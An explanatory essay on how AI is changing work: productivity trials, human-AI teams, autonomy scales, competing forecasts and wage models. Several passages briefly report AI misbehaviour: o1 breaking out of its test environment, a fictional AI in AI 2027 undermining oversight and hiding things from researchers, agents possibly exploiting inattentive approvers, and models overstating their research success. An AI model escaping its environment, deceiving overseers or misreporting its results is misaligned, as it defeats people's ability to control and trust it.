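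Gwern assumes that rivals are free to remove people and that customers reward them for it. A law that requires a doctor's approval takes away that advantage, at least within the country that passes it. Gwern also assumes that the savings exceed the cost of rare failures. Gwern cites the costly failure of automated trading at the firm Knight Capital as a case where competition left few people able to intervene, but the failure also shows that removing people can be expensive.

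Drexler claimed that general agents offered "no compelling value" beyond what services could provide. That may be true for an economy as a whole but not for everyone in it. An investor who doesn't care how they make money might pay a great deal for an agent that looks for opportunities without supervision. Drexler himself saw no sharp line between services and dangerous agents, and expected somebody to build a general agent unless others prevented it. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), he hoped that by then people would have powerful AI services to help defend them.

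### What the products of 2025 and 2026 show

Gwern was right about the demand for agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes AI companies' work on agents to the ordinary business motive of giving users what they want. Karnofsky was right that developers can separate proposing an action from executing it, and some products still require approval before they act. But the separation is easy to undo. Developers made agents largely by giving language models access to software tools and training them to use those tools.

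The evidence on Drexler's model is mixed. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, credits Drexler in his newsletter *Import AI 441* with foreseeing that people would first meet powerful AI as a collection of interacting services. Most commercial agents receive a task and stop when they finish it, which makes them closer to Bostrom's genies than to his sovereigns. However, Drexler pictured many specialised systems, whereas a single general model now translates, writes code and answers medical questions. This weakens his argument that a general agent would be harder to build.

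An AI can also step outside the limits of a bounded task while carrying it out. *Aren't AIs just tools?* cites OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, on the site AI Prospects, Drexler still holds that people can steer superintelligent capabilities through structured workflows, without agents that have their own aims. Nobody has yet run a large part of an economy that way. Nor has anyone shown whether firms whose managers choose between AI-written plans can keep up with firms that let AI choose. This is harder to test in corporate strategy than in chess or trading, because a bad strategy can take years to fail.

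## 2020 to 2024: AI as an assistant

Most of the AI that reached offices in these years was a tool in Karnofsky's sense. A chatbot such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, produced a draft or an answer, and a person decided what to do with it. Economists soon found that this helped people at work a lot, especially less skilled workers. These findings encouraged the belief that AI would mainly help employees rather than replace them. But some of the same data suggested that the person was adding very little.

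### Trials of AI assistants

In early 2023, Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals two writing tasks typical of their occupations, such as a press release or a delicate email (*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*). Before the second task, a random half signed up for ChatGPT and were told they could use it. The other half signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had the same inconvenience. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the work without knowing who had used AI. On the second task, the group not offered ChatGPT took 27 minutes on average. The group offered it took 11 minutes less and received grades that were 18% higher.

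Writers with low grades on the first task improved by one or two points on a seven-point scale, while those with high grades kept them. Both groups saved about ten minutes.

However, a third of the group offered ChatGPT said they submitted its first output unedited. About half said they edited it, but most of them stopped within two minutes of pasting in the text. Although ChatGPT helped the writers a great deal, they did not detectably improve its output. Graders gave the people who used ChatGPT no higher marks than its raw output. Noy and Zhang warned that the tasks suited ChatGPT unusually well, because they called for generic, persuasive prose and required neither accurate facts nor knowledge of a particular company. They expected people to contribute more in real jobs.

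*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied an AI assistant that a company introduced to its customer support staff in stages, which allowed a comparison between those who had it and those who did not yet. The assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% across 5,172 staff. An earlier version of the paper put the gain for novices at 34%. The most experienced and skilled staff became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

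One explanation is that the assistant passed on the best staff's habits to everyone else. For example, a new claims handler would learn how an experienced colleague calms an angry driver, while the experienced colleague would learn nothing new. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), which describes a similar experiment at Alibaba, reports that the evidence fits this explanation.

Results for other professions were mostly similar. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026) summarises three field experiments in which 4,867 software developers completed 26% more tasks with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and junior developers benefited most. It also describes research by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which using GPT-4 improved management consultants' performance by up to 40% on tasks within the model's abilities but worsened it on tasks beyond them. The researchers called this boundary a "jagged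 frontier" because two tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it, so consultants can't easily tell in advance when the assistant will make their work worse.

### Mixed teams in chess

People often said in these years that a human working with AI would do better than either alone. This is a stronger claim than that AI helps people, and testing it requires measuring the person alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same tasks. The claim failed in Noy and Zhang's experiment, where the AI's raw output did as well as the output people had edited.

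The best-known support for the claim came from chess. After IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov promoted advanced chess, in which people play with the help of computers. For some years these mixed teams were stronger than the best computers because people and programs made different mistakes. The programs rarely missed a short tactical sequence, but they misjudged positions whose consequences lay further ahead than they could search. Strong players recognised many such positions from experience. Choosing between programs also took skill. In 2005 two amateurs using three computers won an online tournament whose entrants included grandmasters with their own computers.

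As chess programs improved, they made fewer mistakes that a person could recognise. The human players did not get better at finding the rest, so more of their interventions replaced a good move with a worse one, and human errors came to decide games, as Gwern observed. In 2017 AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself for a day, beat the strongest existing program in a 100-game match without losing a game. People still follow human chess, though not because they expect to see the best moves.

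### When a person should override a more accurate system

A person who is less accurate than a machine can still improve its results if they know which cases to take over. In an invented example, an insurer has 100 claims to pay or refuse. An AI system gets 90 right, and a handler working alone gets 80 right. In 20 cases, the handler has spoken to the claimant and learned things that are not in the file.

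| | 20 claims with a phone call | 80 other claims | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI correct | 12 | 78 | 90 |
| Handler correct | 19 | 61 | 80 |
| Handler decides the 20, AI the rest | 19 | 78 | 97 |

If the handler overrides the AI only on the 20 claims, the insurer gets 97 right, which is better than either manages alone. The total falls to 80 if the handler overrides the AI at every disagreement, because the AI's decisions then have no effect. Even modest overconfidence lowers the total. The AI makes only two mistakes among the other 80 claims, so if the handler reverses ten of the AI's decisions on those claims, at least eight of the reversals are wrong and the total drops to 91 at best.

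When there are only two options, a person will get the most decisions right by overriding the system only if it is more likely to be wrong than right in that particular case. The person should start from the system's average accuracy and depart from it only with specific evidence. The threshold changes if one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. If wrongly refusing a claim is ten times as bad as wrongly paying one, a claims handler should reverse a refusal whenever the chance that the claim is genuine exceeds one in eleven. Many of those reversals will be mistakes, and accuracy may fall, but the total harm will be smaller.

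### What happened across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary, to average results from different tasks. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. If scores follow a bell curve, an average combined result is at about the 41st percentile of what the better one achieves alone.

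The results depended on the kind of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. When people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the combination did better by 0.19. The gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work contains routine parts that a person can leave to AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two.

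Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. When people were better, adding AI improved on their performance by 0.46, but when AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54. One group of researchers had tested both situations with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People identified 81% of bird photographs correctly alone and 90% with the AI. When detecting fake hotel reviews, they were right only 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, as AI improves, mixed teams in other fields may lose their advantage over AI alone, as they did in chess.

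Some combinations of people and AI may still work well despite these averages. The review left out tasks that neither a person nor an AI can do alone, where working together may be most useful. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision, and only three experiments assigned different parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Those three showed a gain on average, but they are too few to be sure of it. Showing people the AI's explanation or its level of confidence, two popular remedies, made no significant difference.

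Most of the AI in that review classified or predicted things rather than generating text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but even with better models they still did 0.35 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Results were again better when the person and the AI divided the work, although the studies differed in too many other ways to show that the division caused the improvement.

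### METR's trials with software developers

Earlier trials had mostly found that AI made software developers faster. But some used simple, artificial tasks, and others counted lines of code or completed pieces of work, which can rise without anybody getting more done. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported a trial by METR that timed developers on their real work. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks, such as fixing bugs, in large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none.

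The developers took 19% longer when they used AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes of the slowdown, many of them specific to this setting, and they warned against applying the result to other work or later models. The slowdown does fit the pattern in customer support, where the most skilled staff had the least to gain. Its size is uncertain because the study had so few developers (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The gap between the developers' estimates and their measured times is harder to dismiss. A company that relied on asking its developers would have concluded that AI was saving them a fifth of their time.

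METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though both estimates are also compatible with a slowdown. METR (2026) considers the figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also put people off. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where developers expected AI to help most, and METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than its estimates. The developers' reluctance to work without AI also suggests a larger saving, although developers in the first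 trial misjudged how AI affected their speed.

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they would not otherwise have bothered with. For example, a researcher might take minutes to build an interactive chart that would once have taken days, even though the project doesn't need one. METR doubts even the lower figures. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 result, reported the smallest gains of any group.

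In November 2026, METR tried a study design that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. It gave participants the same programming task and randomly assigned them one of two Claude models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This measures how much the newer model improved on the older one, but not how much time either saves compared with working without AI. The evidence suggests that most developers are now faster with AI, including many who would have been slower with it in early 2025. Nobody has a good estimate of how much faster, and more code doesn't bring a proportionate increase in finished software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases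 by only 30%.

### From assistance to delegation

By the end of 2024, economists had good evidence that AI assistants help inexperienced people with short, clearly described tasks. They knew much less about what AI could do alone, because few had measured it. Even in *AutoAnalysis*, only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons include a result for AI working alone. An employer who wants to hand over a whole task needs to know how well AI does it alone and how much it costs to check the result.

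Someone using an assistant spends time on every step of a task, whereas someone who delegates spends it on describing the task and reviewing the outcome. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* argues that delegation is worthwhile only when a task has enough steps, so a trial with half-hour tasks can't show what happens with week-long ones. People also choose different work once they can delegate it. METR distinguishes the gain on tasks people already did from the gain on new tasks and the gain in value, and a trial that sets the tasks in advance mostly measures the first.

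Noy and Zhang saw that their results could support opposite predictions about jobs. ChatGPT had made people much faster, largely by replacing their effort. They asked whether a company would get its best advertisements from one senior manager giving ChatGPT general guidance or from ten junior staff writing prompts and editing the results. Their experiment could not answer that because every participant worked alone on a task someone else had defined.

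## 2023 to 2025: scenarios that set out the handover in stages

How a firm should divide its work between people and AI depends on how much of that work AI can eventually take over. From 2023, several groups tried to describe in advance all the stages from AI that helps on request to AI that works without people. Some ranked the stages by what the AI can do and others by what the person still does. In April 2025, two groups also published long, opposing accounts of how quickly the later stages would come.

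### Three sets of stages

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) grades AI in two ways. The first compares its performance with people's. A "competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and an "expert" one as well as the top tenth. The second, shown in the table, describes how a person and an AI system work together. In July 2024, OpenAI gave its employees a list of five stages, which became public through press reports such as Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) and a fuller account by PYMNTS. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names each level after the role of the person using the agent.

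| Scheme | Stage | What the AI does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 0. No AI | Nothing | Everything |
| | 1. Tool | Automates routine sub-tasks | Full control of the task |
| | 2. Consultant | Takes a substantial part, but only when called on | Deciding when to call on it, and the rest of the work |
| | 3. Collaborator | Shares goals and tasks as an equal | An equal share |
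| | 4. Expert | Leads the work | Guidance, feedback and some sub-tasks |
| | 5. Agent | Acts with full autonomy | Answering if the AI consults them |
| OpenAI | 1. Chatbots | Converse | Nearly all the work |
| | 2. Reasoners | Solve problems as well as someone with a doctorate | Posing the problem and acting on the answer |
| | 3. Agents | Act for a user over several days | Delegating and judging the result |
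| | 4. Innovators | Develop or help to develop new ideas | Choosing what to pursue |
| | 5. Organisations | Do the work of a whole organisation | Perhaps ownership and overall aims |
| Feng and colleagues | 1. Operator | Helps on request | Planning and deciding |
| | 2. Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the person | Part of the work, and taking over at will |
| | 3. Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking for advice | Expertise and preferences |
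| | 4. Approver | Does the work unless it is stuck or needs permission | Removing obstacles and approving risky actions |
| | 5. Observer | Makes every decision | Watching, and an emergency switch |

OpenAI's definitions cover only the AI, so the last column is inferred for those five rows. The labels can also be misleading, since DeepMind uses "consultant" for the AI and Feng uses it for the person.

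According to *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026), DeepMind's autonomy levels describe how people choose to deploy a system, while OpenAI's stages describe how complex a task the system can handle. A system at OpenAI's fifth stage could therefore still be a tool that acts only on instruction. OpenAI reportedly presented the upper stages as levels of human-level AI, but *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level* argues that they describe superintelligence, because no single person can do the work of a whole organisation.

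The stages have also overlapped, although a numbered list implies that each begins only when the one before it is complete. By late 2026 AI was speeding up the invention of better AI, which belongs to OpenAI's fourth stage. Yet the third stage requires agents to do several days of work, and OpenAI's own agents still failed at more than half of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours.

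### A claims handler in Feng's five roles

Suppose a driver reports a collision, and their insurer has an AI agent that can read files, write letters and make payments. Feng and colleagues keep the model, its tools and its environment the same at every level and change only the person's role.

An operator plans the work. The claims handler decides to read the policy, then check the repair estimate, then ring the driver. The agent summarises the policy when asked and may suggest that the estimate looks high. It takes no action without the handler's agreement, so the handler hardly needs a way to stop it.

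A handler in the collaborator role shares the planning with the agent. The agent drafts a plan and the handler edits it, perhaps choosing to make the phone call and leave the documents to the agent. They then work in parallel. If the agent starts looking for a garage that doesn't exist, the handler can take over the agent's half of the work.

When the handler acts as a consultant, the agent plans and carries out the work on the claim. It asks open questions when it needs the handler's knowledge or preferences, such as whether the insurer would rather repair this car or write it off. The handler can comment, pause the agent and ask it to redo a step, but may not be able to edit the file or take over the claim.

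The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires permission, such as refusing a claim or paying more than £5,000. When a claim might be refused, the agent decides first, and the approver then answers yes or no. If the answer is no, the agent offers alternatives.

An observer can read the agent's log but cannot object to anything in it. The observer's only control is a switch that shuts the agent off entirely. A claims handler in this role who notices one unfair refusal must either let it stand or halt every claim the agent is working on.

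Moving from consultant to approver takes away more influence than it seems to, because an approver can reject an answer but no longer helps to shape it. Feng and colleagues leave several problems with approval unsolved. A bored approver may agree to everything, and an agent whose aims differ from its user's might exploit that to gain more freedom. The agent also has to recognise which actions are serious enough to need permission. Feng and colleagues offer no middle course like the one on the 1978 scale, where the system announces an action and goes ahead unless someone objects.

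People who manage AI agents have still found the five roles useful. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses them to sort by risk the agents that companies build for themselves, with stricter controls at the higher levels.

### Is autonomy a choice?

Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to work without user involvement, so developers can set it high or low regardless of the agent's capability. Morris and colleagues similarly think that greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible but doesn't determine which level people choose. They give several reasons for choosing a low level. For example, someone learning to drive needs a car that doesn't drive itself.

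Feng and colleagues clearly separate autonomy from capability in their definition, but less clearly in the test they propose. An evaluator first lets the agent attempt a set of tasks alone. If the agent fails too often, the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it succeeds often enough. The agent's autonomy level depends on the least human involvement it needed. A more capable model usually needs less help, even with the same instructions from its designers, so its measured autonomy would tend to rise with its capability.

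Competition is a more serious difficulty. An insurer may decide that a person should approve every refusal, but its rivals need not do the same, and Gwern argued that customers would favour the faster and cheaper firm. Feng and colleagues accept that involving a person can make the result worse when the material is too complex for that person to follow. In such cases the insurer would pay wages for an approval step that also introduced errors.

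AI companies are already under this pressure. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If the staff had done nothing but supervise, they would have had about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work. To direct every step, as an operator does, they would have had to run far fewer agents. OpenAI could still choose to do that, but it would give up more by doing so as the agents become more useful.

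Companies do sometimes accept such costs. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models after an incident involving its AI, according to Fortune, and tightened internal security after seeing early evidence of what its Astra model could do in cyberattacks. By contrast, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes Anthropic speeding up while others called for a slowdown.

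Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body, such as a government agency or a non-profit, could issue "autonomy certificates". The developer would submit an agent with evidence that it stays at or below a certain level of autonomy. The certifier would run its own tests, and the developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the model, its tools or its surroundings. Feng and colleagues present this mainly as a way to inform other developers and auditors. Certificates would protect a cautious insurer from its competitors only if the law, or enough customers, required them from every insurer.

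### "AI 2027": research goes first

*AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and two others, is the best-known story of a fast handover. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, beginning in mid-2025 with agents that make mistakes on everyday tasks. OpenBrain uses its best agents to speed up its own research, including by helping to build better agents, which speed it up further. In the scenario, the company has AI as good as human experts by early 2027. This AI automates AI research, which leads to superintelligence by the end of the year.

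Such a process could plausibly start in AI research, because most of that work happens on computers and an AI company can adopt its own system without persuading a customer or waiting for a regulator. The rest of the economy could change very little in the meantime, so an insurer might still be deciding whether to buy an agent for its claims office while OpenBrain's agents were designing their third generation of successors.

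In the story, people stop contributing to the work well before they lose their jobs. By the summer of 2027, most of OpenBrain's researchers can no longer contribute anything useful. Some do harm by micromanaging their teams of AIs, while others watch the performance scores climb. OpenBrain becomes a corporation of AIs managed by a shrinking number of humans, and one of the AIs starts to undermine their oversight. In Feng's terms, the researchers go from collaborators to observers within months, and they observe poorly because the AI they are watching is hiding things from them.

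According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the scenario's lead author, Kokotajlo, had already moved his median date for an intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028 by the time the scenario came out. He still considered 2027 the single most likely year.

### "AI as Normal Technology": adoption takes decades

Twelve days later, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would change the world greatly but slowly, roughly as electricity and the internet did, and that people would stay in charge of it.

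*AI as Normal Technology* treats the invention of a method, the products that companies build with it and people's adoption of those products as separate stages. Narayanan's slides based on the paper add a further stage, in which people and organisations adapt. Each stage has its own obstacles. If a model can judge insurance claims, a company still has to build a product that works with an insurer's records. The insurer then has to learn which claims to trust it with, retrain its staff, rewrite its contracts and satisfy its regulator. Electric motors took decades to raise factory output much, because owners first had to rearrange their factories around them.

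Narayanan expects most future human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and keeping control of it. Claims handlers, for example, would write the rules for payments, set limits on what the agent may do and investigate odd results. Narayanan argues that people could keep control because most tasks are unlike chess, where AI far outclasses them. A chess computer has all the information and gains from every extra calculation, whereas an insurer estimating the number of storms next year soon reaches a point where more thinking barely helps, whether a person or an AI does it.

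The argument also applies to AI that improves itself. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so self-improvement cannot remove them. For example, a claims agent that made itself more capable would still have to wait for a mechanic to open the car door and look.

*AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Change that starts slowly can still finish quickly. Korinek and Suh's point about new tasks is also awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, because specifying and checking are made up of smaller tasks, which a machine might learn. The best reply is that people can keep control for reasons other than skill, but then the forecast depends on what people decide. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their thesis is partly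 a recommendation. If handlers still set the rules for claims in 2045, this could be because AI needed them or because governments had followed that recommendation.

The two accounts disagree most directly about what happens if AI research itself speeds up. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect a lead in the laboratory to turn into real-world power within a year or so, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to meet the same delays as any other invention.

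### What had happened by December 2026

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was plausible that the company would have an "intern-level" AI research assistant by September 2026 and a real AI researcher by March 2028. In early September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first target. It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (Ammon News, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026). Altman repeated the claim at OpenAI's developer conference on 29 September (Constantin, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*, 2026).

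OpenAI judged this by its own measures. The definition requires a system that can do such tasks but sets no standard for reliability, so an intern that fails at many of them still qualifies. It also keeps a person in charge. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* states that people still set research priorities and judge results. This division of labour matches Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, and it came on the date Altman had given.

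METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

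The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

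In a test described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI asked models to do a piece of research from beginning to end. They had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model learns from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models also overstated their success, so a company that relied on their reports would have needed a person to discover the failure. The test covered only one invention, and AI might do better on another.

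The results from METR and Epoch AI conflict less than they appear to, because a laboratory can speed up a great deal while its researchers remain indispensable. By Amdahl's law, if AI did 41% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go 1.7 times as fast. AI could do that share by writing code and running experiments, without having any good ideas of its own. This calculation is simplified, since research also depends on computing power and AI may change which projects people attempt.

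The first round of the loop in "AI 2027" seems to have happened, and people are still directing the loop. The scenario places the later rounds in 2027.

### Forecasts of full automation

Kokotajlo's group has moved its forecasts back and forth. In January 2026 they expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. By August Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. In November, after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected one in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

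They call AI researchers superhuman, roughly, when a company would rather keep them and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Such a company could still find its people useful. Their next milestone is AI that is better than top experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work. They give a 35% to 65% chance of this before 2028.

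METR's assessment was the largest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues infer from it that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which puts actual progress five months ahead of "AI 2027". Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. When Lifland and colleagues restricted their model to cases that matched the new figure, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. All these methods support moving the date, but several rely on the same uncertain estimate. If the true factor is nearer 1.4, much of the case for the change weakens.

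OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though Altman has said the company may miss that target. Hong and colleagues describe a narrower test by Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, who tried AI on tasks from his own job. It failed all the tasks he tried, but he expected that to change by the end of the decade. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic transformation to take decades. They give no date for the end of human work because they expect people to keep directing and controlling AI.

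These dates are for different events. Lifland and colleagues forecast when AI will be able to do all white-collar work. Their forecast leaves out jobs such as nursing and plumbing, and the time employers take to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly forecast when employers will make those changes. An AI system might be able to do everything in a claims office by the end of 2027, and the insurer could still employ claims handlers ten years later. But Lifland and colleagues would expect AI that capable to shorten the delay by designing the products and reorganising the office.

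## 2024 to 2025: economic models of work when AI can do every task

Economists have built models of what people would earn after full automation, with results ranging from higher wages than ever to wages too low to buy food. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, the economist Trammell (2025) observes that almost all of these models imply that output would grow enormously and labour's share of income would shrink. Wages equal output multiplied by that share, so they could rise or fall, depending largely on what production needs besides people and machines.

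### How firms choose between people and machines

In most of these models, firms decide task by task whether to use a person or a machine, comparing what each would cost for the same amount of work. Joseph Zeira modelled automation this way in 1998. If a claims handler earns £20 an hour and checks two files in that time, each check costs £10, and the insurer will prefer any machine, even a slow one, that can do it for less.

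Acemoglu and Restrepo's *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018) also allowed for new tasks. If the amount of capital is fixed, automation in their model lowers employment and the labour share, and may lower wages. New tasks in which people have an advantage over machines have the opposite effects. This helps explain how average wages could rise through two centuries of automation. But new tasks protect wages only while people keep that advantage, which AGI might end.

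### Comparative advantage and pay

People could still have work even if machines were better at everything. For example, an insurer might still employ a claims handler when it could rent a machine that is better at both checking files and talking to claimants.

| | Files checked in an hour | Phone calls made in an hour | Files given up for each call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 60 | 12 | 5 |
| Handler | 2 | 3 | two thirds of one |

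The handler should make the calls, because a call takes the machine as long as checking five files, but takes the handler less time than checking one. The machine would need 15 minutes to make three calls, and could check 15 files in that time. Economists say the handler has a comparative advantage in phone calls, despite being four times slower at them than the machine.

The same figures limit the handler's pay. An hour of the handler's calls saves 15 minutes of machine time, so the insurer will pay at most what those 15 minutes cost. If the machine rents for £80 an hour, the handler can earn up to £20 an hour. If the rent falls to £4, the limit falls to £1. The handler is as good at the job as before and still has the comparative advantage, but can no longer live on the pay.

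*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) objects to taking reassurance from comparative advantage, because anyone can find a job by accepting a low enough wage. A comment on *What about the horses* adds that the textbook argument usually takes the number of workers as fixed, whereas factories can mass-produce machines. Engines replaced horses even in jobs where engines were only slightly better, because it was easier to build more engines than to breed more horses. The handler's pay therefore depends on how scarce machine time remains, and the example assumes that scarcity.

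### Korinek and Suh's race

Korinek and Suh model production as needing some of every task. They rank the tasks by complexity, which is roughly how much computation a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines can do more complex tasks, but only people can do those beyond the current limit.

Each advance in automation affects wages in two ways. It raises output and makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, because plentiful machines take over work that scarce people were doing. It also pushes wages down, because the displaced people compete for the remaining tasks. The first effect is stronger early on and the second is stronger later, so wages rise and then fall if the amount of capital (machines, buildings and equipment) is fixed.

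In Korinek and Suh's model, wages fall later when there is more capital. People stop being scarce once machines can do a share k/(1 + k) of all tasks, where k is the amount of capital per worker. That share is 50% with one unit of capital per worker and 91% with ten. In one illustration with ten units, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before the share reaches 91%. Rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that automation was safe for workers, since wages might be highest just before they collapsed. After the collapse, people do some of the same tasks as machines, and a worker earns only as much as a unit of capital.

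Automation also makes capital more profitable, so people invest in more of it, and this makes workers scarce again. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. In one scenario, there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, so machines never finish automating them. With the parameter values they chose, wages in this scenario eventually grow by 2% a year if machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and by 18% a year if they take over 9%. Beyond that, faster automation slows wage growth because investment can't keep up. If machines take over more than 18% of the remaining tasks each year, wages end up equal to the return on capital and stay there.

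If there is a limit to how complex tasks can be, machines eventually become able to do all of them, and wages collapse however much people save. Korinek and Suh simulated this with AGI arriving in five years and in 20 years, the two ends of the range Geoffrey Hinton estimated in May 2023.

| Scenario | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and never finish | Grows about 2% a year | Rise roughly in line with output |
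| AGI in 20 years | Growth eventually reaches 18% a year, doubling output about every four years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| AGI in five years | Growth takes off sooner | Collapse after about three years |

In the scenario where wages recover after a burst of automation, the recovery starts around the ninth year.

The simulations' values imply that wages in the AGI scenarios end at about 36% of their starting level. This figure deserves little weight because it rests on the assumption that a unit of capital can do as much of any automated task as a worker can. Trammell calls the calculation of the final wage "misguided", because an economist could hold a different parameter constant, with equal justification, and get a very different answer. In Trammell's example, wages depend heavily on how much capital it takes to build a robot that can replace a person.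 If it takes a lot, most of the additional capital goes into equipment that makes workers more productive, and wages can rise even under full automation.

Korinek and Suh also considered a government that slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. In the 20-year scenario, the government would have no reason to intervene until year 14. After that, wages would keep growing instead of collapsing. The policy reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy produces almost none of what it could have produced without it.

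### Restrepo's model

Restrepo simplifies further. Production uses only people and compute. For each kind of work, the total amount done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is the human labour devoted to it, Q is the compute devoted to it, and α is the compute required to reproduce one unit of human work. If compute is measured in machine-hours, α for an hour of the claims handler's phone calls is 0.25, and for an hour of checking files it is about 0.03. Output depends on the amounts of all the different kinds of work, and doubling all of them doubles output. With AGI, α is finite for every kind of work, and Restrepo assumes that compute then grows without limit.

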